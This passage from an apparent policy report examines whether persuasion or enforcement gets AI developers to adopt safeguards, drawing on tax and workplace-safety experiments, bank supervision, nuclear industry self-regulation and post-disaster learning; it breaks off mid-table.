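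The closest interview evidence concerns companies that have suffered cyberattacks. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) uses 69 expert interviews and a workshop to study how lawyers and insurers affect the response to an attack. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), by three members of the same team, explains that lawyers have come to run the response partly because their involvement is supposed to keep the findings confidential.

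Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) says that lawyers cut back further on written reports and recommendations after an American court made a company hand its forensic report to the people suing it. According to The Stack, a technology news site, lawyers often tell investigators not to write that something is best practice. The researchers concluded that these practices make companies worse at learning from attacks.

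But the fear of leaving a written record doesn't seem to stop most companies from protecting themselves. Route Fifty also reports that participants in the same research generally thought the benefits of preventing attacks far outweighed the legal risk from what they wrote down. If AI developers are similar, their lawyers will have more influence over what they say about a change than over whether they make it. A persuaded developer might quietly fix the safeguard and call it a routine update, so its silence about the argument is not evidence that the argument failed.

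Lawyers can also strengthen a regulator's position. A developer that ignores a testing body's detailed written warning will look worse in court than one that never knew of the problem, so the warning raises F without mentioning any penalty. A regulator that wants to persuade could discuss the problem first and then record only what the developer will change, with no finding of fault.

### Waiting for rivals

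A company can be fully convinced and still do nothing, because it would lose too much by acting alone. The developer from the earlier example, having received a trusted warning, expects the safeguard to avert 10 units of harm from its own model, at a loss of 4 units in money and delay. Suppose it has one rival in the same position. A developer that adds the safeguard alone loses a further 9 units in business, because customers dislike the extra refusals. The table shows the first developer's net gain.

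| | Rival adds the safeguard | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adds it | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 9 = −3 |
| Developer waits | 2 or 9 | 0 |

The bottom left figure depends on how much of the rival's lost business our developer can pick up. If it is short of computing power and can pick up only 2, it would rather add the safeguard when the rival does (6 against 2) and wait when the rival waits (0 against −3). It will add the safeguard if it thinks the rival is more than about 43% likely to do so. A regulator can help just by telling each company what the other has agreed to.

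If our developer can pick up all 9, waiting is better by 3 whatever the rival does, so a promise from the rival wouldn't change its choice. The regulator could try to convince the developer further, but p would have to rise from 0.5 to above 0.65. An expected penalty of more than 3 for waiting, applied to both companies, would also make it add the safeguard. The rival would do the same, and each would end up with 6 instead of 0, so a convinced developer might even ask for such a rule.

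In that case the penalty mainly serves to constrain the rival. An outsider who saw the developer act only after the rule took effect would conclude that it had needed a threat, even though it already believed the warning.

Kagan and colleagues found a similar problem among the pulp mills. The company behind one mill in British Columbia spent $1 billion on new facilities and for a time bleached its pulp without any chlorine compounds. The paper was cream instead of bright white and cost more, and the mill lost so much money that it partly retreated. Managers elsewhere saw it as an experiment not to repeat. Across the industry, the largest cuts in pollution came when companies bought expensive equipment in response to pending or expected rules. The rules worked partly because they implied that competitors would have to buy it too. The researchers found little evidence that urging managers to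 do better could replace regulation when the changes were this expensive.

Mills did more than their permits required when the improvements were cheaper. At the nine American and Canadian mills with comparable figures, discharges of oxygen-consuming waste averaged 38% of the permitted amount. Committed managers made steady progress through training, maintenance and measures that also saved money, and pressure from neighbours and campaigners led some mills to improve further. But even committed managers needed support from their superiors. At a mill owned by a corporate raider, the environmental manager blamed the owner's philosophy for a "huge trust chasm" with the local community.

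The lesson for AI is probably that developers can be persuaded to repair a filter more easily than to postpone a launch by three months. The comparison has limits, since pulp is a commodity and buyers mostly care about price. An AI developer might win some customers by being safer, which would shrink the 9 in the table.

### Policies that stop at the document

Decoupling can happen even when executives are sincere. An executive approves a policy, a compliance team writes it up, and the engineers carry on as before because nobody has changed their deadlines. Deng and colleagues often found this gap between policy and practice in early studies of AI companies. Newer studies describe mandatory checklists, internal audits and review boards, but staff in some of these studies worry that the work is turning into box-ticking. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, where privacy or discrimination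 law already applied, companies formally required fairness testing but seldom assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. It describes companies as moving from principles to specific requirements in research, testing and release decisions. Its references include frameworks that Google and IBM have published about themselves, but a company that had decoupled its policy from its practice would publish one too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that a developer that released a model without following its own safety protocol might not be violating any existing law.

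Researchers disagree about whether vague rules make decoupling worse. Deng and colleagues draw on Edelman's account of how companies responded to unclear duties under American discrimination law by setting up personnel procedures. Courts treated these procedures as evidence of good faith even where practice had not changed. On this view, a vague rule lets a company decide what counts as compliance, and the company will tend to choose something that takes little effort.

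Privacy officers gave nearly the opposite picture. Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function* drew on almost 100 interviews in five countries and found that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States. Their *Privacy on the Ground* (2024) describes these two countries as having more ambiguous regulation and the strongest privacy management. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended to build compliance processes separate from ordinary work. This may be because an unclear rule forces a company to employ someone senior to interpret it, and that person then has a say in how products are built.

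Five countries are too few to settle this, and privacy officers may overrate how much they achieve. The two findings could also both be true if vague rules help only where the person interpreting them has some authority over products. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they identified. A testing body that can only make requests could apply this by asking a company that has agreed to a policy for an example of its effect, such as a launch it delayed or a model that engineers changed because of it.

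## Controlled experiments on letters and visits to firms

Controlled experiments can show what a company would have done if no regulator had contacted it, because researchers choose at random which firms to contact and then compare them with the rest. Interviews rarely show this. No published experiment seems to have tested a regulator's arguments on AI developers. The closest experiments are about tax and workplace safety, and in all of them the authority that contacted firms could also punish them.

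The small number of frontier developers limits what an experiment can show. If a regulator picked three out of six at random and warned them of a danger, the strongest result would be that exactly those three added a safeguard. But there are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so if the warning had no effect and three developers were going to act anyway, this result would still occur by chance one time in 20. If two of the warned developers acted and one of the others did too, a result at least that favorable would occur by chance half the time.

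### An appeal and a threat, both by post

The most direct comparison of a moral appeal with a threat comes from Israel. In *Deterrence and moral persuasion effects on corporate tax compliance*, Ariel (2012) randomly divided 4,395 corporations into three groups. The tax authority sent 731 of them a letter that warned of fines and prosecution and mentioned new auditing methods. Another 732 got a letter about the public services that taxes pay for, which didn't mention punishment, and the remaining 2,932 got no letter. Ariel compared the sales, tax payments and deductions that the companies reported in early 2007 with those from a year earlier.

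Overall, neither letter made a statistically significant difference to compliance. Companies that received the moral letter claimed more in deductions, which Ariel takes as a sign that such appeals can backfire. However, CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such studies, reports no significant differences between the groups, so the higher deductions may be due to chance.

In the decision rule's terms, the moral letter was meant to raise H, the harm a company counts as its own, and the threatening letter was meant to raise q, the chance of a penalty. The trial varied none of the four conditions. Every company already knew it had to pay tax, the tax authority sent both letters, and nobody could argue back. Checkel would probably have predicted that the moral letter would fail in these circumstances. But the threatening letter did no better, so the trial doesn't show that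 pressure works where persuasion fails.

Written threats led to large increases in tax compliance in the Dominican Republic. In *The 100 Million Nudge*, Holz, List and colleagues tested messages to more than 56,000 firms and 28,000 self-employed people. Each message emphasised one of two penalties for tax evasion, prison or public naming. The results may differ from Israel's because of the threats themselves, the two countries' tax systems, or the size of the trials. Company revenues vary so much that the Israeli trial, with 731 threatening letters, might have missed a real effect.

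### What a visit adds

In early 2015 the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), ran an experiment on 12,172 firms that its algorithm had flagged as likely to be falling behind on payroll taxes (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, 2020, *Heard it through the Grapevine*). The IRS sent letters to 4,069 of the firms, assigned officers to visit 4,209 and left 3,894 alone. Firms still on the list a quarter later got the same treatment again. The letter said that the firm's payments had fallen and explained the firm's duties, the possible penalties and where to find help. The IRS told officers to focus on giving information and discussing the firm's position, though they could take a case further.

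Visits increased firms' tax payments by an average of $3,686 in the next quarter and $1,652 in the fourth quarter after the visit. They also raised the share of firms paying some tax in the first quarter by 12.9 percentage points, from 58% among firms that the IRS left alone. Letters raised that share by three points for a single quarter and had no detectable effect on the average amount paid.

A visit differs from a letter in several ways. The firm hears from a person, and its owner can ask questions and explain what went wrong. The visit also makes a penalty seem more imminent. Boning and colleagues couldn't separate these effects because every visitor came from the tax authority.

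*Don't Blame the Messenger* (Ortega and Scartascini, 2015) reports an experiment with Colombia's national tax agency that varied how a message was delivered while keeping its content nearly constant. The agency randomly assigned 20,818 people and firms with unpaid taxes to a letter, an email, a visit from an inspector or no contact. All three versions of the message covered the debt, the penalties, possible legal action and a moral appeal. About 5% of the group that was not contacted paid something.

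| | Letter | Email | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number assigned | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,042 |
| Share the agency actually reached | 38% | 88% | 25% |
| Rise in the share paying, whole group | 4 points | 15 points | 13 points |
| Estimated rise among those reached | 8 points | 17 points | 88 points |

The figure of 88 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If visits added 13 points across the whole group and inspectors reached only a quarter of it, simple division gives a rise of a little over 50 points among those they reached. Local offices also had some choice over whom to visit, although the researchers found no sign of a serious bias. Even at 50 points, a visit had a far larger effect than a letter. The published version, *Don't blame the messenger. The Delivery method of a message matters* (Ortega and Scartascini, 2020), also finds that among messages that arrived, visits had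 the largest effect, followed by emails and then letters. Firms and individuals responded about equally overall, but firms seemed to respond more to an inspector.

Ortega and Scartascini think that visits work partly because they are expensive. An agency with a fixed budget can prosecute only some of the people it warns, so the chance of prosecution after a warning is

q = E / W

where E is the number of prosecutions it can afford and W is the number of warnings it gives. The Colombian agency put the cost of a letter at $0.50 and the cost of a visit at $8. Suppose, to use invented totals, that it has $800 for warnings and can afford ten prosecutions. It can send 1,600 letters or make 100 visits, so q is about 0.6% after a letter and 10% after a visit. A debtor who finds an inspector at the door can reasonably conclude that the agency has singled him out, however polite the inspector is.

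On this account, a testing institute that cannot punish anyone has an E of zero. Visits from its staff leave q at zero unless the developer expects the staff to report to a body with more power. Without that expectation, a visit would have to influence the developer by some means other than the threat of punishment.

Emails cost the Colombian agency almost nothing and still did better than letters, so the price of a warning can't fully explain its effect. Ortega and Scartascini suggest that people reading an email were already at a computer and could pay online, which in the decision rule is a lower c, the cost of making the change. They also cite research on election campaigns, where nobody faces a penalty for not voting. In one such study, canvassing in person was about six times as effective as post at getting people to vote. The visits in their own experiment were up to ten times as effective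 as letters, and they attribute part of the difference to fear of enforcement. Comparing voters with tax debtors is rough, but it suggests that meeting someone face to face has an effect separate from that fear.

### Advisers who pass the word on

In the American trial, the visits also affected firms that no officer went to see. Boning and colleagues looked at the other clients of the visited firms' individual tax preparers, an average of 23 clients for each firm in the experiment. In the fourth quarter after the visit, each of these clients paid about $243 more than it otherwise would have. Over the year, the increases totalled 1.2 times the effect on the visited firms. They were slow to appear, probably because preparers speak to their clients only a few times a year. The researchers found no similar effect across all the clients of a tax preparation company, so the news seems to have spread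 through individual preparers.

AI developers share advisers too, such as outside law firms and testing organisations. An argument that convinces one of these advisers might reach several developers without the regulator repeating it. But news of a penalty would spread the same way, and the tax preparers were probably telling clients that the IRS had started visiting firms.

### Inspectors who may find something new

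Safety inspections are closer to what an AI tester does, because an inspector can point out a danger that the owner has missed. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted for at least five years, and the researchers found no significant effect on jobs, sales or survival.

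Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that the study was a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation, but a US Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence as moderate. The inspecting agency had picked firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the pool, so they chose a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. That group may have included firms that the agency had selected but not inspected.

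A later study by the same three researchers avoided this problem. From 2001 to 2010, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to decide which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the researchers followed 13,251 of them. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, workplaces drawn in the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

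*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect for the same programme, with 9% fewer serious injuries in the five years after each inspection. The 3% figure is probably lower partly because it doesn't adjust for the fact that OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it drew, and later inspected about a quarter of those it hadn't drawn. However, the 3% figure is safer to rely on because the researchers chose that measure before they saw the results. Inspections probably do reduce injuries, but by somewhat less than the California study suggested.

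According to Levine's testimony, the inspected firms may have become safer because they fixed a violation, learned something from the inspector, or simply became more aware of safety. Learning from the inspector would be persuasion, while fixing a violation to avoid a fine would be a response to pressure. Nobody has separated the effects of persuasion and pressure, which would require sending some firms an inspector with the same expertise but no power to penalise them.

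### How far the results carry over to AI developers

| Trial | Uncertainty | Messenger | Deliberative argument | Private setting | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariel | Low throughout | Same | None | Same | In one letter only |
| Holz and colleagues | Low throughout | Same | None | Some messages threatened publicity | Prison or publicity |
| Boning and colleagues | Low throughout | Letter or officer | Possible during visits | Private, by post or in person | Nearer with a visit |
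| Ortega and Scartascini | Low throughout | Letter, email or inspector | Little, as inspectors had a script | Private, in writing or in person | Same words, but nearer with a visit |
| Levine and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues | Not measured | Inspector or nobody | Possible, but not recorded | Private, on site | Inspectors could penalise |

None of these trials deliberately varied uncertainty, and none compared a speaker firms trusted with one they distrusted. Whenever the messenger changed, the apparent chance of a penalty changed too. The trials are therefore decent evidence that firms respond to in-person visits from an authority with enforcement powers, but poor evidence about Checkel's conditions.

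The firms in the tax trials also had little to learn, since they knew they had to pay tax and, in Colombia, the debtors had declared the debts themselves. None of the letters contained evidence of a danger that the firm didn't know about, so none was meant to raise p. Ariel's result is a reason to expect little from a letter that appeals to a developer's sense of public duty, but it doesn't show how the developer would react to a working attack on its model, which could surprise it. Unlike a company that has declared its own tax debt, however, a developer can dispute what a test result means or how much protection is enough.

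Nearly all the firms were small. Half of those in the American tax trial had 14 employees or fewer, the California firms averaged 34, and Ariel left out Israel's 500 highest-earning companies and every company listed on the stock exchange. Boning and colleagues compared the largest tenth of their firms, with at least 67 employees, with the smallest tenth, which had no more than two. Visits brought in $6,595 more from the larger firms in the first quarter, but had a similar effect on whether a firm paid anything. That is mild evidence that size doesn't weaken the effect of a visit, at least up to a hundred or so employees. In a firm of 14 people, the officer may well be talking to the owner, whereas an official who visits a frontier developer is more likely to meet policy staff, who then have to convince the rest of the company.

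Some of these trials measured success without relying on what firms said about themselves. The tax authorities knew what each firm had paid, although Ariel also used the sales and deductions that companies reported. Levine and colleagues counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because inspectors often tell firms to keep better injury logs, and a firm with better logs appears more dangerous. In the late 1980s, very large American factories reported more than twice as many injuries after OSHA fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. If a regulator persuades an AI developer to monitor its models more closely, the developer may likewise report more incidents, so a rising count would not mean that the regulator had failed.

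The IRS experiment also shows how case reports about AI developers can overstate the effect of government contact. One quarter after the visits, 78% of the visited firms were no longer on any of the agency's risk lists, compared with 67% of the firms that nobody had contacted. The visits therefore accounted for about 11 percentage points, but someone who had studied only the visited firms would have credited the visits with all 78. Firms were listed because their payments had recently dropped, and many such drops reverse without intervention. Governments also often contact AI developers just after something has gone wrong, when some improvement is likely anyway.

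Results from voluntary schemes can be misleading in a similar way. Members of one OSHA programme had injury rates far below their industry's average. In his testimony for a hearing on the programme, Levine pointed out that members needed a low injury rate to join and stay in, so they would have looked safe even if the programme did nothing. If the developers that agree to outside testing were already more careful, their better record is not evidence that the agreement changed them.

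A testing institute could still run an experiment by randomising flaws instead of developers. It would send the developer a written report of every flaw it found, and randomly choose which reports to follow with a meeting between its engineers and the developer's. It would retest each model a month later. This would vary deliberative argument while keeping the messenger, the developer and the background threat the same, and a few dozen flaws might be enough to reveal a large effect. The most dangerous flaws would have to go straight to a meeting. The results would apply to repairs, not to decisions such as delaying a launch.

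## Inspection and supervision records in other industries

Mine inspectors, bank supervisors and nuclear regulators have spent decades asking companies to take fewer risks, and their records show what happened when companies refused. The regulators didn't choose at random how to treat each company, so the records are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments. But they cover situations the experiments did not, such as technical disputes with large firms and the years after a disaster.

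John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, examined 39 coal mine disasters for *To Punish or Persuade* (1985) and blamed them on corporate crime rather than miners' errors or unstoppable natural forces. He still concluded that inspectors should usually try persuasion first, and punish the companies that take advantage of it.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) developed this into a general theory in *Responsive Regulation*. They argue that an inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Companies respond to punishment by looking for loopholes, officials respond with ever more specific rules, and managers who were trying to behave well resent being treated as crooks. Regulators also have to rely on persuasion where technology changes faster than anyone can write rules, as it does in AI. But when money is a company's main motive, it will exploit a regulator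 that only persuades.

### From persuasion to closing the plant

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to start with persuasion and escalate step by step if it fails. In their main example, the regulator has six steps:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. Civil fines
4. Criminal prosecution
5. Shutting the plant or suspending its licence
6. Revoking the licence for good

Ayres and Braithwaite draw the enforcement steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. The regulator moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and forgives it once it complies. A second pyramid applies to whole industries, starting with self-regulation and ending with detailed government rules and automatic punishment. Because stricter regulation would apply to the whole industry, each company has a reason to want its rivals to behave.

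The middle steps matter because a drastic penalty is hard to use. A broadcasting regulator that can only take a station off the air can't do much about a minor breach, and the station knows this. A government that can only ban an AI model or leave it alone has the same difficulty. The EU AI Office formally has something like a full pyramid, while the UK's AISI has only the first step and part of the second, since it can write a warning but can't follow it with a fine.

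The rule that the regulator follows is called tit-for-tat. John Scholz, a political scientist, took it from game theory, where players who meet repeatedly do well by cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's yearly costs are these:

| | Cooperative inspector | Punitive inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 4 | 9 |
| Company evades | 0 | 7 |

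In a single encounter, evading is cheaper whatever the inspector does. Over several years with a tit-for-tat inspector, a company that always complies pays 4 a year, while one that always evades pays nothing in the first year and 7 in every later year. After three years the evader has paid 14 and the complier 12, and the gap keeps growing. Evading for one year and then complying also costs more, at 9 over two years (0 + 9) compared with 8 (4 + 4) for complying in both.

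Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails if the two sides meet only once and the company cares only about money. Frontier developers and governments deal with each other repeatedly, but a developer that expected a single launch to decide its future might treat that launch as their last encounter.

Companies also have reason to stall, even if they expect to comply eventually, because negotiation postpones the cost of a safety measure and may reduce it. Escalation weakens this incentive by making each month of delay more expensive.

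### What inspectors saw

Braithwaite and his colleagues interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, and found that some companies took expensive steps without being threatened. Nursing homes agreed to costly changes in places where the regulator never took legal action. Managers said they did so because it was the law or because they agreed with the inspector about what was best for residents. One drug company kept fairly high standards in a poor country that had effectively no drug regulation. So argument alone can be enough, although Ayres and Braithwaite do not estimate how often.

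An inspector gave Braithwaite a less flattering explanation. The inspector would tell owners that everyone in the room cared most about the residents, knowing that this was often untrue but that no owner could admit it. This is the cornering tactic Krebs and Jackson described, and it worked in a private meeting. A regulator that avoids the press may therefore still be cornering a company rather than convincing it.

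Managers also used inspectors to win arguments with their own head offices. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on a repair. Friendly inspectors heard more of this than stern ones. But Ayres and Braithwaite think people pass on such information partly because they fear punishment themselves, so an agency that never punishes would hear less. An AI testing institute without enforcement powers might have the same problem, since an employee takes a risk by talking to it and can't be sure that doing so will lead to any action.

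Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price-control agency during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the agency could credibly punish the 5%. These figures were his impressions rather than measurements, but they explain why Ayres and Braithwaite want a threat of punishment even where most companies mean well. On this view, punishment serves partly to reassure companies willing to comply that they aren't foolish to do so.

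The most ambitious part of Ayres and Braithwaite's theory concerns regulators they call "benign big guns". A study of 96 Australian agencies had found a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks and seize gold, but preferred to talk privately. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that the more severe the final penalty, the more business a regulator can settle by talking. They admit that their data can't show whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency may leave its powers unused because it doesn't need them or because it is afraid to use them.

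Regulators can also gain compliance by appearing more powerful than they are. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors, who could threaten only trivial fines, talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and acted as if compliance were inevitable. A weak AI regulator may be able to do this too, but not for long, because frontier developers employ lawyers who can look up its powers.

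### Tests on Australian firms

Regulators in many countries adopted responsive regulation before anyone had tested it as a whole. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked Australian firms how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during an investigation and how they had responded. Nielsen and Parker tested two versions of the theory. In the tit-for-tat version, the agency gets tougher or softer depending on whether the firm cooperates. The restorative version puts more weight on respectful discussion and repairing the harm.

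The study found little evidence that the agency was playing tit-for-tat. Where it did, there was a small amount of evidence that firms changed their behaviour and none that they changed their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that restorative treatment improved attitudes, but no sign that it improved behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite had hoped that one strategy would improve both attitudes and behaviour.

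This is a problem for anyone who hopes to change AI developers' practice by argument, because the firms whose attitudes had improved apparently did not change their behavior. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Nielsen and Parker measured how firms perceived the agency, and firms that already approved of the law may have been more inclined to describe the agency as respectful.

The same researchers' work on Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, was more encouraging. Parker and Nielsen found that firms that saw the ACCC as a threat did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Those that saw it as both strong and fair did more and also had better attitudes, but only a minority of firms saw it as both. Under the four conditions, the ACCC's fairness makes it a trusted messenger, and its strength provides the background threat. However, managing compliance means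 things like training and procedures, which a firm can have without breaking the law less often.

Braithwaite has since put less weight on the pyramid of penalties. In *Responsive regulation*, on his website, he describes flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid, and adds a second pyramid of rewards and support for companies that exceed the standard. He also lists studies he regards as evidence that the approach works, including a systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, he goes further and gives up the big-gun idea as a general theory of social action, because nonviolent movements do worse when they are backed by a violent wing. That evidence is about armed struggle, and fines on companies may well work differently.

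### Threats that nobody carries out

Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation enforcement*, studied American mines from 2004 to 2009. During that period the government first raised penalties and then, from late 2007, tried to complete every inspection the law required. Higher penalties had no effect on safety while inspections stayed at their old rate, but accidents fell significantly when inspections increased as well. This differs from the decision rule, in which doubling a fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it.

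Older records also suggest that inspections reduce accidents. Boden (1985), in *Government regulation of occupational safety*, used data on 535 underground coal mines to estimate that 25% more inspections would have reduced fatal accidents by 13%. Gray and Scholz (1989), in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, studied injuries and inspections at 6,842 American factories between 1979 and 1985. They predicted that 10% more inspections that led to penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. They too found that the chance of a penalty and its size had unequal effects.

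Like the randomised inspections, these figures don't separate the effect of argument from the effect of threat, but they suggest that managers give more attention to an inspector they expect to meet than to a maximum fine in a statute. A research review summarised in ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, similarly found strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries when regulators impose them, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of them does.

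That suggests a regulator may not be able to rely indefinitely on powers it doesn't use. If the same is true of AI, a small fine that one developer has paid may influence the others more than the threat of a much larger one. But mine operators face modest penalties for familiar hazards, whereas an AI developer that risks losing permission to sell its main product has a much stronger reason to study the law before anyone enforces it.

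### Silicon Valley Bank's confidential warnings

American bank supervisors keep almost everything they tell a bank confidential, and the bank has to do the same, because news of a serious warning could cause a run. This confidentiality makes bank supervision a useful test of whether privacy helps regulators get firms to do what they ask.

Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. In April the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It also released many of its supervisors' letters to the bank, which are normally confidential, so outsiders could see what the supervisors had said and when.

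Bank supervisors give their warnings in writing after an examination. A "matter requiring attention" is a problem the bank has to fix within a reasonable time, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent. The bank's board replies with a plan, and supervisors check later whether the bank has carried it out. If it hasn't, they can escalate in steps, much as in an enforcement pyramid. They can lower the bank's rating or ask the board to sign a memorandum of understanding, which is still confidential. Beyond that, they can issue public orders and fines.

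When the bank failed, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021 supervisors sent six about how the bank managed its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back). In May 2022 they sent three more about its board, risk management and internal audit. That August they rated its governance and controls as deficient and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, which they still hadn't issued when the bank failed seven months later.

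Interest rates were the other main danger, because the bank had put much of its deposits into long-term bonds that lost value as rates rose. In April 2022 the bank changed the assumptions in its own model, which made this risk look smaller. Supervisors did not issue a formal finding about the modelling until November.

The review gives several reasons why supervisors didn't escalate. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and it had moved to a new supervisory team, with time to adjust to stricter standards. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof and show that they had followed due process. They kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus while the problems got worse. Barr linked this to a policy change under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the account. Both men had an interest in the findings, and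 the Federal Reserve was investigating itself.

At least two of the four conditions were present. The exchanges were private, and the supervisors were professionals who could support their findings with the bank's own records. But they had no next step that the bank had to expect soon. Confidentiality may have made this worse, because investors and large depositors, who might have pressed the bank to act, didn't know about the warnings. A testing institute that reports only to the developer also gives up this kind of outside pressure.

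One bank's collapse doesn't show that confidential warnings usually fail, because the letters to banks that heeded them and survived stay secret. The review found that similar banks had far fewer open warnings, but this is only weak evidence that warnings worked there, since those banks may have had fewer problems to begin with.

The supervisors' hesitation is probably the most useful part of the case for AI regulation. They knew about many of the weaknesses and had the power to act, but they wanted stronger evidence first. Evidence about AI models is often less certain than evidence about bank accounts. A regulator that escalates only when everyone agrees could wait until the harm has happened, so it helps to set in advance how long a warning may stay open.

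### Nuclear operators as their own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, wrote many new requirements. Later that year, electricity companies set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect their plants and press them to do better than the rules required.

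The title of Joseph Rees's book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to nuclear companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. In the decision rule, a rival's accident counts towards a company's own harm, H, so an operator with a good plant had a reason to care about safety at the worst one.

INPO meets Checkel's condition that speakers come from the listener's own group better than almost any government agency does. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its staff had served in the nuclear navy. Its inspection teams included people on loan from other companies' plants. A control-room supervisor could hardly dismiss their advice as coming from officials who had never run a reactor. The people on loan also took what they learned back to their own plants.

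Expert advice still wasn't enough at some plants, so INPO turned to the chief executives. It rated each plant and kept the ratings from the public, but revealed them to the chief executives at a yearly meeting. Peers applauded the executives with excellent plants, while those with poor ones had to sit in the same room. Rees treats this embarrassment as one of INPO's main sources of influence.

That is pressure as much as persuasion, and other pressures reinforced it. The industry's collective insurer required companies to belong to INPO. The NRC could shut down a plant, and Rees argues that INPO's authority depended partly on that power.

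INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's senior management, and early in 1988 the company's president and chairman announced their departures. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the government had closed the plant.

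American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1980s than at the start. INPO deserves some of the credit, but during the same period the NRC introduced new rules and the companies feared another accident. AI developers would also find INPO's approach harder to copy. Most electricity companies then had regional monopolies, so lending an engineer to another plant didn't help a competitor. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers examine its safeguards would be showing them some of its most valuable work.

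### How long the alarm lasts

Managers are easier to persuade after a disaster, because those who had thought a danger was remote now have evidence that it isn't, and they have few settled views about what to do next. James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, wrote that a bad accident can produce dramatic conversions to the "safety faith", but that these are all too often short-lived (Reason, 1997). He thought organisations become safer by changing their daily practices, not through anything like a religious experience.

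Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler describe a cycle in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). After a serious error, an organisation pays more attention to safety and makes fewer errors while that attention lasts. The good record then helps make safety seem less urgent, the organisation turns to other goals, and the risk of another serious error rises. On this account, a manager can go through the whole cycle without deciding that safety matters less.

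NASA, the American space agency, is the best-known example. It reorganised its safety work after the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, but it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that several old problems had returned, including schedule pressure and too little concern when equipment behaved unexpectedly. NASA had no competitors or shareholders, and its staff had known the astronauts who died, so it had better reasons than most organisations to remember the lessons of Challenger.

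Economists measured a shorter period in a study of American underground coal mines after 2000. They estimated that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state were between 17% and 83% lower. Productivity was 11% lower, which suggests that the mines had changed how they worked and that the changes slowed production. The range for accident rates is very wide, and the second-year result doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

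Disasters change regulators as well as companies. In 1996 four miners drowned at the Gretley colliery in New South Wales after breaking into flooded old workings. The state's mines inspectorate had relied on an approach known as "advise and persuade", but it moved towards deterrence after the accident. *Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) uses this history to examine how inspectors and companies come to trust or distrust each other. Such a shift makes it harder to tell why companies became safer after an accident, because the accident raises p, the company's belief in the danger, in the same months that the regulator raises q, the chance of a penalty. Case reports on AI developers after incidents have the same problem.

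Alarm over the Three Mile Island accident led to the creation of INPO, which still inspects American reactors more than four decades later. In the months after the accident, its founders hired staff, fixed a schedule of visits and tied membership to insurance so that inspections would continue after executives stopped worrying. An AI regulator that finds a developer unusually receptive after an accident could first ask for commitments that are awkward to abandon, such as a standing contract with outside testers.

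### Whom regulators choose to persuade

Inspectors rarely treat companies alike. They tend to reason with managers they trust and to punish those who have already let them down, and this can make persuasion look better than it is. Suppose that a regulator deals with two kinds of firm, and that these invented figures are the shares that would fix a hazard:

| | If persuaded | If fined |
|---|---|---|
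| Careful firms | 90% | 90% |
| Careless firms | 40% | 60% |

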